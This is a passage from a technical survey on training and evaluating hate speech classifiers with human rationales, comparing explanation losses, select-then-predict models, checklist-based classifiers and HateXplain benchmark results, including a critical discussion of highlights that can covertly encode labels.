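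This is good evidence that an explanation loss can remove a shortcut that people have located exactly. Rationales for hate speech locate a shortcut less precisely, because annotators mark the reasons for a label and the shortcut is somewhere among the unmarked words. If a developer treats every unmarked word as irrelevant, the penalty also covers words such as "not", which can reverse the meaning of a post but which annotators may leave unmarked. A small gradient also doesn't prove that the model ignores a word, as Sundararajan and colleagues showed with a function that levels off.

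Deleting words during training avoids that last problem. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization*, remove short phrases and score each word by averaging the resulting falls in probability. Their loss penalises scores for words outside the human rationale and rewards a large change in the probability of the correct label when all the rationale words are removed. For a correctly classified post, that change is essentially the comprehensiveness of the rationale. A high comprehensiveness score for such a model therefore partly measures how well the training worked, and is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same score for an ordinary model.

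Using attention takes less computation than either method. Mathew and colleagues guide the weights that the classification token puts on the other tokens in BERT's final layer. They reason that the token's final vector, which determines the label, will then draw on the words that people marked. But the earlier layers have already mixed information from different tokens, so these weights don't determine which words the vector draws on.

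Researchers disagree on which attention weights to guide. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that guide every head in every layer, some heads in every layer, or only the final layer. Eilertsen and colleagues guide a single head. Herrewijnen and colleagues guide the average of the heads in the final layer, so individual heads can still be far from the target. If the target for a word is 0.5, half the heads can give it 0.9 and the other half 0.1.

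Attention rollout covers all the layers, which makes it a global method in Ferreira and colleagues' terms. A local method covers one layer and leaves the others unconstrained, so a global one should be harder to satisfy without changing what the label depends on. Abnar and Zuidema report that the computation for rollout is proportional to the number of layers times the square of the number of tokens, or about 7,500 units for a 25-token post and 12 layers. They also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much can flow from each token to the top layer. Its computation grows with the square of the number of layers times the fourth power of the number of tokens, or about 56 million units for the same post.

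The compute a method needs also affects whether it remains available as an independent check. Ferreira and colleagues guide final-layer attention, rollout or gradient times input, which are fast enough to use during training, and reserve slower methods such as DecompX for examining the finished models.

A developer can also skip attribution methods and add a second output to the model, called a rationale head. For each token vector h_t, it calculates the probability that an annotator would mark the token:

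q_t = σ(v · h_t + a)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The label still comes from the classification token through the usual final layer, and neither v nor a has any part in it. The head could therefore mark "vermin" correctly while the label depends on "they". Because both outputs use the same encoder, learning to mark words may still affect the labels, but the objective does not require the two outputs to have the same reasons. This is a weaker link than the one Zaidan and Eisner built, where the marks depended directly on the weights that decided the label. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, note that developers can also train a learned rationale extractor to be faithful, which restores some of the connection.

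### Turning marks into a target

Human marks are ones and zeros, so they must be converted to values that add up to 1, as attention weights do. The simplest conversion divides each mark by the number of marked words. If the first two words of "filthy vermin live here" are marked, the target is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The other common conversion applies softmax to the marks and gives about (0.37, 0.37, 0.13, 0.13).

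The softmax target still assigns 27 percent of the attention to unmarked words, and if a model gives them less, the loss pushes their share back up. The problem grows with the length of the text. In the film reviews that Herrewijnen and colleagues use, the average text has 489 tokens, of which 33 are marked. A softmax target for such a review puts about 84 percent of the attention on unmarked tokens, even though each marked token gets 2.7 times the weight of an unmarked one.

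Mathew and colleagues deal with this by dividing the marks by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.2 would change the four-word target to about (0.497, 0.497, 0.003, 0.003). Because they start from the share of annotators who marked each word, the temperature also determines how much a minority's marks count. In "they are vermin and should leave", all three invented annotators marked "vermin" and one marked "leave". Their targets are 0.29 and 0.15 at a temperature of 1, but 0.87 and 0.03 at a temperature of 0.2. Muscato and colleagues object that attention supervision assumes one rationale from a majority vote and so hides reasonable disagreement. Averaging the annotators' marks and then applying a low temperature has nearly the same effect.

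Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022), in *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, found a different flaw. When a post is hateful without any openly abusive word, annotators may mark most of it. If they mark all of it, every word gets the same weight, which is also the target that Mathew and colleagues use for normal posts. The explanation loss then trains the model toward the same attention whether annotators marked every word or none. Both ways of converting the marks into weights have this flaw, because both force the weights to add up to 1.

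Marking individual posts takes a lot of work, so some developers build targets from a word list. Joshi and colleagues describe lists of words that count as important in every post and lists of words that count as unimportant. Penalties on identity terms are based on the second kind of list. A list takes less work and covers the whole dataset, but it applies in the same way to an insult and a quotation of that insult.

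### Measuring the distance

For n words with attention weights a_i and targets t_i, the main distances are:

absolute error = (1/n) Σ |a_i − t_i|
squared error = (1/n) Σ (a_i − t_i)²
KL divergence = Σ t_i ln(t_i / a_i)
order loss = Σ over marked words of [min(a_i / a_max − 1, 0)]²

In the order loss, a_max is the highest attention weight on any unmarked word. In the KL divergence, words with a target of zero add nothing.

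Suppose the model's attention on "filthy vermin live here" is (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) and the target is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Every weight is wrong by 0.3, so the absolute error is 0.30 and the squared error is 0.09. The KL divergence is 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. Joshi and colleagues also divide this by the number of words, which gives 0.23. The order loss is 2 × (0.2/0.3 − 1)², or 0.22. The table compares this attention with two others.

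| Attention on "filthy", "vermin", "live", "here" | Absolute error | Squared error | KL divergence | Order loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| 0.26, 0.26, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.28 | 0 |

In the last row, the model's attention is almost entirely on "filthy", which a moderator might well accept as a reason. Absolute error is lower for this row than for the first, but squared error and KL divergence are higher, even though the attention in the first row is mostly on unmarked words. KL divergence grows especially quickly when a marked word gets very little attention, so it pushes the model to spread its attention over everything the annotator marked, including words that only completed a phrase.

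Mathew and colleagues use cross-entropy, which is 1.61 for the first row. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the target, so training with either one updates the parameters in the same way.

Order loss requires only that every marked word get at least as much attention as every unmarked one. The second row meets this requirement even though 48 percent of its attention is on unmarked words. Joshi and colleagues recommend this loss for noisy rationales, in which some marked words are unimportant. It restricts the exact weights less than the other distances do, but a wrongly marked word must still get at least as much attention as every unmarked one.

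Herrewijnen and colleagues tested order loss, absolute error, squared error, KL divergence and a loss that adds up the attention on unmarked words. None was consistently better than the others.

### Setting λ

The distances differ greatly in size, so the same λ can make the explanation loss dominate training or have almost no effect. Herrewijnen and colleagues measured all three for an untrained BERT on the film reviews and found a KL divergence of 0.084, an absolute error of 0.0007 and a squared error of 0.0000008. Attention spread over hundreds of tokens leaves only a small gap at each one, and squaring shrinks it further. A classifier that gives two labels equal probability has a classification loss of 0.69, so with λ at 1 the squared error would contribute about a millionth of the total loss.

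According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, several studies leave λ at 1, including the comparison of distances by Joshi and colleagues. In such a comparison, a distance could do badly merely because its values are small. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore measure both losses on the untrained model and rescale the explanation loss to match the classification loss, so that the two start out equal when λ is 1. They then search for the values of λ and the learning rate that give the best F1 score on held-out labelled texts.

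Mathew and colleagues also chose λ by classification performance and settled on 100. In the four-word example, the KL divergence of 0.92 would then add 92 to the total and the label would add 0.11, so training would almost entirely adjust attention until it came close to its target. They report that raising λ improved classification, plausibility and sufficiency but lowered comprehensiveness. They note that other developers could instead choose λ for the best explanations.

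Ross and colleagues warn against relying on held-out performance to choose λ. If the held-out data contain the same shortcut as the training data, a model that stops using the shortcut may score worse, and the search will reject the λ that fixed the problem. HateXplain carries this risk because its held-out posts come from the same mixture of Twitter and Gab as its training posts. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the label and explanation losses are about the same size, which meant a λ of 1,000 in most of their experiments. If λ is much too high, the labels have little effect on training and the model does no better than guessing.

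Ferreira and colleagues also try a version that replaces the fixed λ with a limit:

minimise the classification loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b

They set b close to the lowest explanation loss the model can reach. This forces the guided attribution to match the rationale about as well as it can, however much accuracy the model loses. This setting is therefore more useful for studying how a close match affects a model than for building a good classifier.

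### Masked rationale prediction

Kim and colleagues avoid choosing λ by training on the rationales first and the labels second. They give each token a 1 if more than half the annotators marked it and a 0 otherwise. All tokens in normal posts get a 0, so a normal post no longer has the same token targets as a hateful post marked from beginning to end.

In the first stage, the model receives the words and some of the marks, and predicts the other marks. Kim and colleagues turn each mark into a vector and add it to the token's input vector. They hide a random half of the marks by replacing their vectors with zeros. For "filthy vermin live here", the input might show that "filthy" is marked and "here" is not, and the model would predict the marks for "vermin" and "live". The loss is computed only on the hidden marks.

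In the second stage, Kim and colleagues replace the part of the model that predicted the marks with a new, randomly initialized final layer. They then fine-tune the whole model on the labels alone, without any marks in the input.

They argue that seeing some of the marks teaches the model to judge a word by its context. In their tests, hiding half the marks led to better classification than hiding all of them and having the model predict them from the words alone. However, the model can also guess hidden marks from nearby visible ones. Annotators often highlight whole phrases, so a mark on "filthy" makes a mark on "vermin" likely whatever the words mean.

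The second stage does not require the label to depend on the marked words. The encoder starts with parameters that can recognise those words, but fine-tuning may keep this ability, leave it unused or overwrite it. However, the objective also does not guide any attribution scores. If attention or LIME scores agree better with the human marks afterwards, it cannot be because training pushed those scores towards the marks, as an explanation loss on attention does.

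### Better explanations and better generalisation

Researchers claim two main benefits for training on rationales. The first is better explanations, because the model's highlights come closer to the reasons people give. The second is better generalisation to out-of-domain data. For example, a spelling habit from Gab may be useless for classifying posts on another site, but an insult that an annotator marked is probably still a reason for the same label there. Du and colleagues claim both benefits for their models, which they call "credible".

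Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, forcing them to agree with human knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results are a reason to doubt that attention describes behaviour faithfully, so a lower explanation loss on attention would not show that the behaviour had changed.

Better accuracy on new data does not by itself show that the rationales helped. Ross and colleagues note that penalising the gradients of all inputs, with no human knowledge about which ones matter, can also improve generalisation. To attribute an improvement to the rationales, a study has to compare training that uses them with training that applies an equally strong penalty without them.

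## Models that must predict from their own rationale

A classifier trained with an explanation loss still reads the whole post, so its label can depend on words outside the highlight. Select-then-predict models use two networks to try to prevent this. A selector reads the post and picks a few words, and a classifier labels the post from those words alone. For example, given "they are vermin and should leave", the selector might pass only "vermin" to the classifier.

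### Learning to select words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a pair on beer reviews without any human rationales. Their selector gives each word a probability of being kept, and the software draws a selection from these probabilities. With z_t = 1 for a kept word and 0 for any other, training minimises

cost = (error in predicted rating)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

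The λ₁ term is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the number of kept words. The λ₂ term is a continuity penalty, which grows each time the text switches between kept and dropped words, so it favours whole phrases. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. In the example post, keeping "vermin", "should" and "leave" would give a total penalty of 3λ₁ + 3λ₂, or 9λ₁. Keeping "and" as well would close the gap between "vermin" and "should" and reduce the total to 4λ₁ + λ₂, or 6λ₁. A word can therefore appear in the highlight just because it fills a gap.

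The reviews rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. For appearance, 96 percent of the selected words came from sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance, compared with 81 percent for an attention model and 38 percent for a support vector machine. The selector therefore found the right topic, but a word in the right sentence may still have nothing to do with the rating.

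The selector must either keep or drop each word, and this all-or-nothing choice makes it hard to train. Lei and colleagues (2016) sampled selections and adjusted the selector towards those with lower loss. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) describes this approach alongside later ones that replace the hard choice with a continuous approximation. Training by sampling can be unstable. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) ran a BERT version of the 2016 method five times on short sentences labelled for sentiment, changing only the random seed, and its F1 score ranged from 0.49 to 0.83.

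Their own method, FRESH, avoids the problem by training the parts separately. Developers first train an ordinary BERT model on full texts and score its tokens with any attribution method, such as attention or gradients. They keep either the highest-scoring tokens or the continuous passage with the highest total score, then train a new BERT model on the kept tokens alone. The table gives the F1 score of the best version of each method.

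| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues' method | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH loses little accuracy on film reviews, where a rationale containing 30 percent of the text is still over 200 words long. It loses the most on single sentences, which average 17 words, so the classifier sees only three or four words. Social media posts are closer in length to these sentences than to the reviews, so a moderation system that used FRESH would probably lose accuracy too.

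### Faithful by construction

Jain and colleagues call FRESH "faithful by construction". In an ordinary BERT classifier, a high score on "leave" may reflect information that the vector for "leave" contains about "vermin". FRESH's final classifier receives only the kept words and computes their vectors from scratch, so dropped words cannot enter its calculations. The highlight is therefore a complete list of the final classifier's inputs, even if the attribution that produced it explained the first model poorly.

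This guarantee does not extend to the selector, which reads the whole post. It might keep "vermin" because the post contains "they", and the highlight would not show this. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not readily explain why it selected a particular rationale, or how the classifier uses it. To understand why a post got its label, a moderator needs an explanation of both networks, but select-then-predict shows only the text that the selector passes to the classifier.

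### Selected words as a code

The selected words can also carry information that has nothing to do with their meaning. Suppose a selector first classifies a post as hateful or not, then keeps a comma if it is and a full stop if it isn't. It would keep the comma in "they are vermin, and should leave." and the full stop in "they brought dinner, and it was lovely." The classifier only has to learn that a comma means "hateful". Together, the two models can be as accurate as the selector's hidden decision, with the lowest possible sparsity penalty for a non-empty highlight. The explanation is faithful in the narrow sense, because the punctuation mark was the classifier's only input.

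*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes codes of this kind, including one that keeps the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called them "Trojan explanations" and tested whether existing models allow them. They trained a separate network to predict a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For Lei and colleagues' method, the network was right 69 percent of the time on film reviews (chance is 50 percent) and 41 percent of the time on news classified into four topics (chance is 25 percent). For FRESH, the figures were 54 and 35 percent.

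Positions may be informative simply because reviewers who liked a film put their verdict in a different place from those who didn't. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that their result shows only that the classifiers could use the positions, not that they did. FRESH's lower figures make sense because its selector and classifier are trained separately and so cannot develop a code jointly. But its classifier can still learn any pattern in the selections.

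A misleading highlight is harder to notice when its words are sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a positive review of a film about the history of Iran, whose writer was disappointed only that the film was so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, so it predicts that this one is negative. It then passes "disappointed" to the classifier, which has learned to treat the word as negative because the selector keeps it mainly in reviews it has already predicted to be negative. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the label, but the highlight makes the error look like an ordinary mistake about one word.

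Training the selector on human rationales makes this failure more likely, because annotators would mark "disappointed" as a reason but not "Iran". In hate speech detection, the word driving the prediction could be "Muslim", while the highlighted word is an insult used as a joke. A developer who trusted the highlight would add more jokes to the training data, which would not address the model's reliance on "Muslim".

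*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network, trained to predict the label from the words left over. The training objective penalizes the selector unless this network does clearly worse than the main classifier. With the comma code, the leftover text still contains "vermin", so the penalty is high. A selector that relies on "Muslim" would also have to highlight it if the leftover words would otherwise reveal the label. The paper proves that the optimal solution to this objective satisfies the paper's conditions for a good rationale, but training may not find that solution.

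Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the classifier first labels the full post. A selector then looks for a highlight, a set of words that would produce the same label on their own, and the system checks that they do. Accuracy does not fall, and the highlight cannot be a code for the label because the classifier has already chosen the label. However, the highlight is only evidence that supports the label, and the classifier may also have used other words.

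### Training for three goals at once

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, also let the classifier read the full text, but train it to depend on the highlight. A second network, the extractor, scores every token, and the top-scoring share forms the highlight. The objective has three parts:

total loss = classification loss + α_f × faithfulness loss + α_p × plausibility loss

The plausibility loss trains the extractor to match human rationales. The faithfulness loss trains the classifier, using its results on the full text, the highlight alone and the text without the highlight. The part for comprehensiveness is

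max(−m, L(full text) − L(text without highlight)) + m

where L is the classification loss and m is a margin that sets how large a gap is enough. Take the classifier from the earlier example, which gives the full post a 0.90 probability of being hateful and gives 0.35 without "vermin". With m = 1, its loss is 0.11 − 1.05 + 1 = 0.06. The classifier that relies on "they" still gives 0.88 without "vermin", so its loss is about 0.98. Training therefore pushes the second classifier to become less confident when "vermin" is missing, which an explanation loss on attention does not directly require.

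The extractor and classifier can be separate networks or share an encoder. Sharing gives the extractor more access to the information used to predict the label, while separate networks give it more capacity to match human rationales. In both designs, picking the top tokens stops the faithfulness loss's gradient from reaching the extractor's scores. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) estimates this gradient by comparing the tokens selected before and after a small change to the scores. The faithfulness loss can then change which tokens are selected as well as how the classifier responds to them.

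The table compares the methods on e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The composite score is the average of the results for faithfulness, plausibility and classification, after each measure is rescaled so that the worst system in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Token-F1 | Label F1 | Composite |
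|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ordinary classifier | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 90.8 | 0.53 |
| FRESH | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 72.9 | 0.46 |
| UNIREX, shared encoder | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 90.6 | 0.84 |
| REFER, faithfulness loss only | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 90.7 | 0.76 |
| REFER, both losses | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 91.1 | 0.96 |

FRESH has perfect sufficiency by design because its classifier reads only the highlight. Its low comprehensiveness shows that a highlight can be sufficient even when the remaining words could have produced the same label. REFER scores well on every measure here, with almost no conflict between faithfulness and plausibility.

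The conflict is clearer on CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Adding the plausibility loss to REFER raised Token-F1 from 0.38 to 0.69, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.28 to 0.12 and sufficiency worsened from 0.00 to 0.15. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini report a 3 percent improvement in the composite score over earlier methods on this dataset, but in their detailed results UNIREX with separate networks scored slightly higher (0.813 against 0.808). Chan and colleagues report an average improvement of 32.9 percent over the strongest earlier methods on five datasets. The composite score depends on which systems are compared, so these percentages are less informative than the separate scores.

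A more serious problem is that UNIREX and REFER train on losses derived from comprehensiveness and sufficiency, then use the same two measures to evaluate faithfulness. As with Du and colleagues' models, good scores are therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than they would be for an ordinary classifier.

Two of REFER's results support this caution. On e-SNLI, sufficiency was 0.05 for correct predictions and 0.16 for wrong ones, while Token-F1 fell only from 0.80 to 0.70. A moderator most needs the explanation to be right when the model is wrong, but in those cases the highlights accounted for less of the model's confidence, even though they still matched human highlights fairly well.

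Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also tested the e-SNLI models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. Training with the explanation losses improved sufficiency from 0.31 to 0.07 (lower is better), but accuracy fell from 67.1 to 66.1 percent. Accuracy should have risen if the human rationales had replaced the shortcuts.

### Making the deletion test valid

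Training can also prepare the model for a deletion test without fixing how the highlight is chosen. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* proposes this for BERT-like models, which already have a mask token. Their original training usually hides only 12 or 15 percent of the tokens, or about three in an average HateXplain post, while a deletion test may hide any share from none to all. Ordinary fine-tuning uses no masks, so the model is likely to lose its ability to handle them.

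The proposed fine-tuning randomly masks tokens in the training texts, so the model learns to classify texts with gaps. Random masking rarely hides exactly the words that an attribution ranks highest, so developers then apply a statistical test to check whether the masked texts used in the evaluation resemble what the model has learned to handle. If the texts pass, a drop in probability after masking "vermin" is much easier to attribute to the missing word.

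This process uses no human rationales, so it does not push the model towards plausible words. If the classifier relies on "they", a valid test should reveal that. Unlike retraining after deletion, the test also applies to the model the developer will use. The developer still needs an attribution method to propose the important words, but can now compare several methods on the same classifier and keep the one that does best.

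### Deciding from a checklist

*xList-Hate* uses answers to questions, rather than selected words, as the step between the post and the label. A large language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a post, each in a separate run. They ask whether the post:

- targets people for a protected characteristic
- insults them for it
- uses slurs or stereotypes
- dehumanises a group
- blames a group for society's problems
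- calls for exclusion
- threatens or wishes harm
- incites violence
- expresses the writer's own view, as opposed to a quotation, a report or a joke
- would make members of the group feel attacked

The ten answers, but not the text, go to a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no branches learned from labelled posts. For a post insulting women, the path through one tree recorded that the post used a slur or stereotype, expressed the writer's own view, contained no threat, was dehumanising, and did not assign blame for social problems. The tree gave posts with these answers a 0.60 probability of being hateful.

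This explanation can express things that no highlighted word contains. In the earlier post "my uncle calls them vermin and he is wrong", a highlight on "vermin" omits the writer's disagreement, but the checklist includes a question about it. In a similar case from *xList-Hate*, the model treated violent song lyrics as a quotation, and the tree classified them as not hateful by a narrow margin, although the dataset labeled them hateful. The path through the tree also shows how the answers combine, so a user can dispute an answer and a developer can see whether changing it would change the label.

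The answers are no better explained than a selector's choice of words. The language model writes a short justification before each answer, but nothing guarantees that the justification is the actual reason for the answer. The language model is unlikely to develop a code like the comma, because it does not train with the tree and is never asked for the final label. But it is told that it is an expert in hate speech detection, so a general impression of the post could influence all ten answers. Some answers are also doubtful. In one example, the model counted "lunatics" as a slur or stereotype, which contributed to a label of hateful.

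The tests covered eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each was either fine-tuned on one hate speech dataset or used to answer the checklist, with a tree trained on the same dataset. The measure was AUC, the chance that a random hateful post scores higher than a random harmless one, averaged over four datasets not used in training.

| Training data | Models for which the checklist did better | Mistral 7B, checklist | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned |
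|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0 of 8 | 0.885 | 0.890 |
| HateXplain | 5 of 8 | 0.885 | 0.862 |
| Stormfront | 3 of 8 | 0.854 | 0.796 |

Fine-tuning therefore did better in 16 of the 24 comparisons. The checklist's largest advantage may also reflect a training run that went wrong. Mistral 24B had an AUC of 0.901 with the checklist and 0.658 after fine-tuning on HateXplain, but it reached 0.910 after fine-tuning on Measuring Hate Speech.

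*xList-Hate* puts more weight on relative AUC, which is the AUC on new data divided by the AUC on the training dataset's own test posts. The checklist usually does better on this measure, partly because its AUC on those test posts is lower. When HateXplain was the training data, Mistral 7B's AUC on HateXplain was 0.826 with the checklist and 0.925 after fine-tuning. A poor classifier can also have a high relative AUC. The encoder DeBERTa had the highest, 194 percent, but its AUC was 0.149 on HateXplain and 0.288 on new data, both far worse than guessing.

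The checklist has a clearer advantage over asking the same language model directly whether a post is hateful. On HateXplain, Mistral 24B had an AUC of 0.625 with the direct question and 0.802 with the checklist and trees trained on other datasets. Some of this gain may come from the labelled posts used to train the trees, which the direct question did not have. The checklist is slower, taking about 1.2 seconds per post for Mistral 24B on a single graphics card. If a platform changes its rules and the ten questions still cover what the new rules prohibit, developers can reuse the stored answers and retrain only the tree.

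## Comparisons on hate speech data

Most hate speech research keeps the standard design, in which the classifier reads the whole post, and adds an explanation loss. These papers usually report better agreement with human rationales. Their tables also contain evidence on whether the highlighted words matter for the label, but the teams chose and scored their highlights differently, so some of the comparisons are less informative than they seem.

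### HateXplain's first results

Mathew and colleagues published the first comparison together with the dataset. They trained two versions each of BERT and a recurrent network with an attention layer. One version learned only from labels, and the other also learned to match its attention to the human rationales. They explained every model with its attention weights and with LIME, highlighting the five highest-scoring tokens because annotators had marked about five per post.

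| Model | Explanation | Accuracy | IoU-F1 | Token-F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, labels only | Attention | 0.621 | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent, labels only | LIME | 0.621 | 0.162 | 0.386 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| Recurrent, with rationales | Attention (guided) | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| Recurrent, with rationales | LIME | 0.629 | 0.174 | 0.407 | 0.343 | −0.075 |
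| BERT, labels only | Attention | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, labels only | LIME | 0.690 | 0.118 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT, with rationales | Attention (guided) | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, with rationales | LIME | 0.698 | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

BERT with rationales was the most accurate model, but its attention had the worst sufficiency, and few of its highlights passed the IoU threshold. The recurrent network with rationales agreed best with the annotators, but its accuracy was 7 points lower. Mathew and colleagues conclude that models should not be judged on accuracy alone, and that a slightly less accurate model with better explanations may be preferable for some tasks.

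The low IoU-F1 scores result partly from the fixed highlight length, because the overlap must exceed 0.5 to count as a match. If an annotator marked two words, a five-word highlight that includes both has an overlap of 2/5. If the annotator marked ten, five correct words give exactly 0.5, which is still too low. When each highlight counts as one set of words, a perfect ranking can pass only on posts with three to nine marked words.

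The explanation loss affects the two kinds of model differently. In the recurrent network, it raised the Token-F1 of the guided attention from 0.369 to 0.506, so the highlights matched the annotators' marks much more closely. Comprehensiveness hardly changed, meaning that removing the highlighted words affected the prediction about as much as before, and sufficiency got slightly worse.

In BERT, guided attention was further from the human marks than ordinary attention, although the loss was meant to bring it closer. Mathew and colleagues do not explain this. The uniform targets for normal posts may have contributed, since they train the model to spread its attention evenly within each of these posts, which make up about two fifths of the data.

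LIME's comprehensiveness on BERT rose from 0.436 to 0.500, the highest value for BERT in the table. LIME is non-guided here, so the rise reflects a real change in how the model's probabilities respond to missing words. But LIME's Token-F1 fell from 0.468 to 0.452. The model came to depend more on the five words LIME found, but those words were no closer to the ones people had marked. The study reports one figure per model and no measure of spread, so differences this small may not recur in a second training run.

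A model can rely on some of the same words as an annotator and still choose a different label. One of the study's example posts repeats a slur against Holocaust remembrance and praises Hitler. According to LIME, both versions of BERT relied on several of the words the annotator had marked, but they labelled the post offensive, while the annotator had labelled it hateful.

### One guided attention head

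Eilertsen and colleagues' method, supervised rational attention, guides one of BERT's 144 attention heads with a squared error and a λ of 10. The IoU-F1 was 0.539, against 0.130 for plain BERT's attention and 0.118 for LIME on plain BERT. Accuracy was 0.696, about the same as before. In the abstract, they describe the explanations as more faithful and 2.4 times better than the baselines. The 2.4 is the ratio of 0.539 to the recurrent network's 0.222.

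The second claim has much less support. The guided head's comprehensiveness was 0.417, compared with 0.447 for plain BERT's attention, 0.436 for LIME on plain BERT and 0.500 for LIME on the BERT that Mathew and colleagues trained with rationales. Its sufficiency was −0.013, better than all three. So the guided head highlights words that are enough for the prediction, but removing them lowers the model's confidence no more than removing plain BERT's highlights does.

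Even these comparisons are unreliable, because Eilertsen and colleagues do not seem to have run the baselines themselves. Their baseline figures match the 2021 table to three decimals, apart from a few entries for the recurrent networks. They also do not say how many tokens they highlighted. Their precision was 0.937 and their recall 0.579, which implies roughly six highlighted tokens for every ten marked ones. A rule of five tokens per post would be unlikely to produce such high precision, since a post with two marked tokens would have a precision of at most 0.4. If the new highlights are shorter than the old ones, that alone would tend to lower their comprehensiveness.

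Eilertsen and colleagues trained the same model with λ set to zero, which is a fairer baseline. In the table, "correlation" means the correlation between the head's attention and the human marks.

| λ | Macro F1 for labels | Correlation | IoU-F1 | Token-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.671 | −0.084 | 0.019 | 0.122 |
| 0.05 | 0.670 | 0.475 | 0.397 | 0.540 |
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.587 | 0.503 | 0.619 |
| 10 | 0.683 | 0.624 | 0.537 | 0.648 |
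| 100 | 0.694 | 0.649 | 0.572 | 0.678 |

Plain BERT has a Token-F1 of 0.122 here and 0.497 in the 2021 table. The 2021 score comes from the final layer and a five-token rule, while this one comes from a single head that was not trained to highlight anything. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of which words plain BERT relied on.

A λ of just 0.05 moved the head's attention most of the way to the human marks without changing the label score. The choice of head also made little difference. Eilertsen and colleagues tried each of the 12 heads in the same layer and got an IoU-F1 between 0.528 and 0.551. They present this as evidence that the method is robust, but it also suggests that one head in a BERT model can easily be trained to match the annotators' marks while the other 143 work as before. Wiegreffe and Pinter's models similarly kept their predictions with very different attention.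 Testing comprehensiveness at λ = 0 could have helped to decide between these readings, but the paper reports neither faithfulness score for that model.

The choice of baseline matters just as much for the fairness scores. Each score is the chance that the model rates a random toxic post (hateful or offensive) above a random normal one, with posts chosen according to whether they mention a particular group. The scores for ten groups are then combined, with the worst scores weighted most heavily.

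| Model | Both posts mention the group | Only the normal post does | Only the toxic post does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT, 2021 figures | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| BERT with rationales, 2021 figures | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
| Single head, λ = 0 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.817 |
| Single head, λ = 10 | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.819 |

In their main results, Eilertsen and colleagues report 0.714, 0.718 and 0.835 for λ = 10. These scores are almost the same as those of their own model at λ = 0, so the explanation loss had little effect. The first score is worse and the third much better than the 2021 figures for plain BERT, which the paper discusses as a trade-off. Most of this apparent trade-off was already present at λ = 0, so it must come from some other difference between the two studies.

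They also tested the method on HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments in Portuguese. The guided head scored better at finding the words people marked, with an IoU-F1 of 0.716, compared with 0.586 for LIME and 0.660 for SHAP on an ordinary classifier of the same type. It scored much worse at finding the words the prediction needs, with a comprehensiveness of 0.454, against 0.909 for LIME and 0.846 for SHAP. The LIME and SHAP figures come from an earlier study, so the highlight lengths may differ again, but the comprehensiveness gap is far larger than the one in English.

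Two of the paper's examples are informative. The first is a post comparing refugees to rabid foxes in a chicken coop, which the dataset labels hateful. The unguided model assigned probabilities of 0.07 to hateful and 0.90 to offensive. In the guided model, attention moved to the metaphor and the probability of hateful rose to 0.39, though offensive remained the top label at 0.60. Both changes are desirable, but two training runs can differ on a single post for many reasons.

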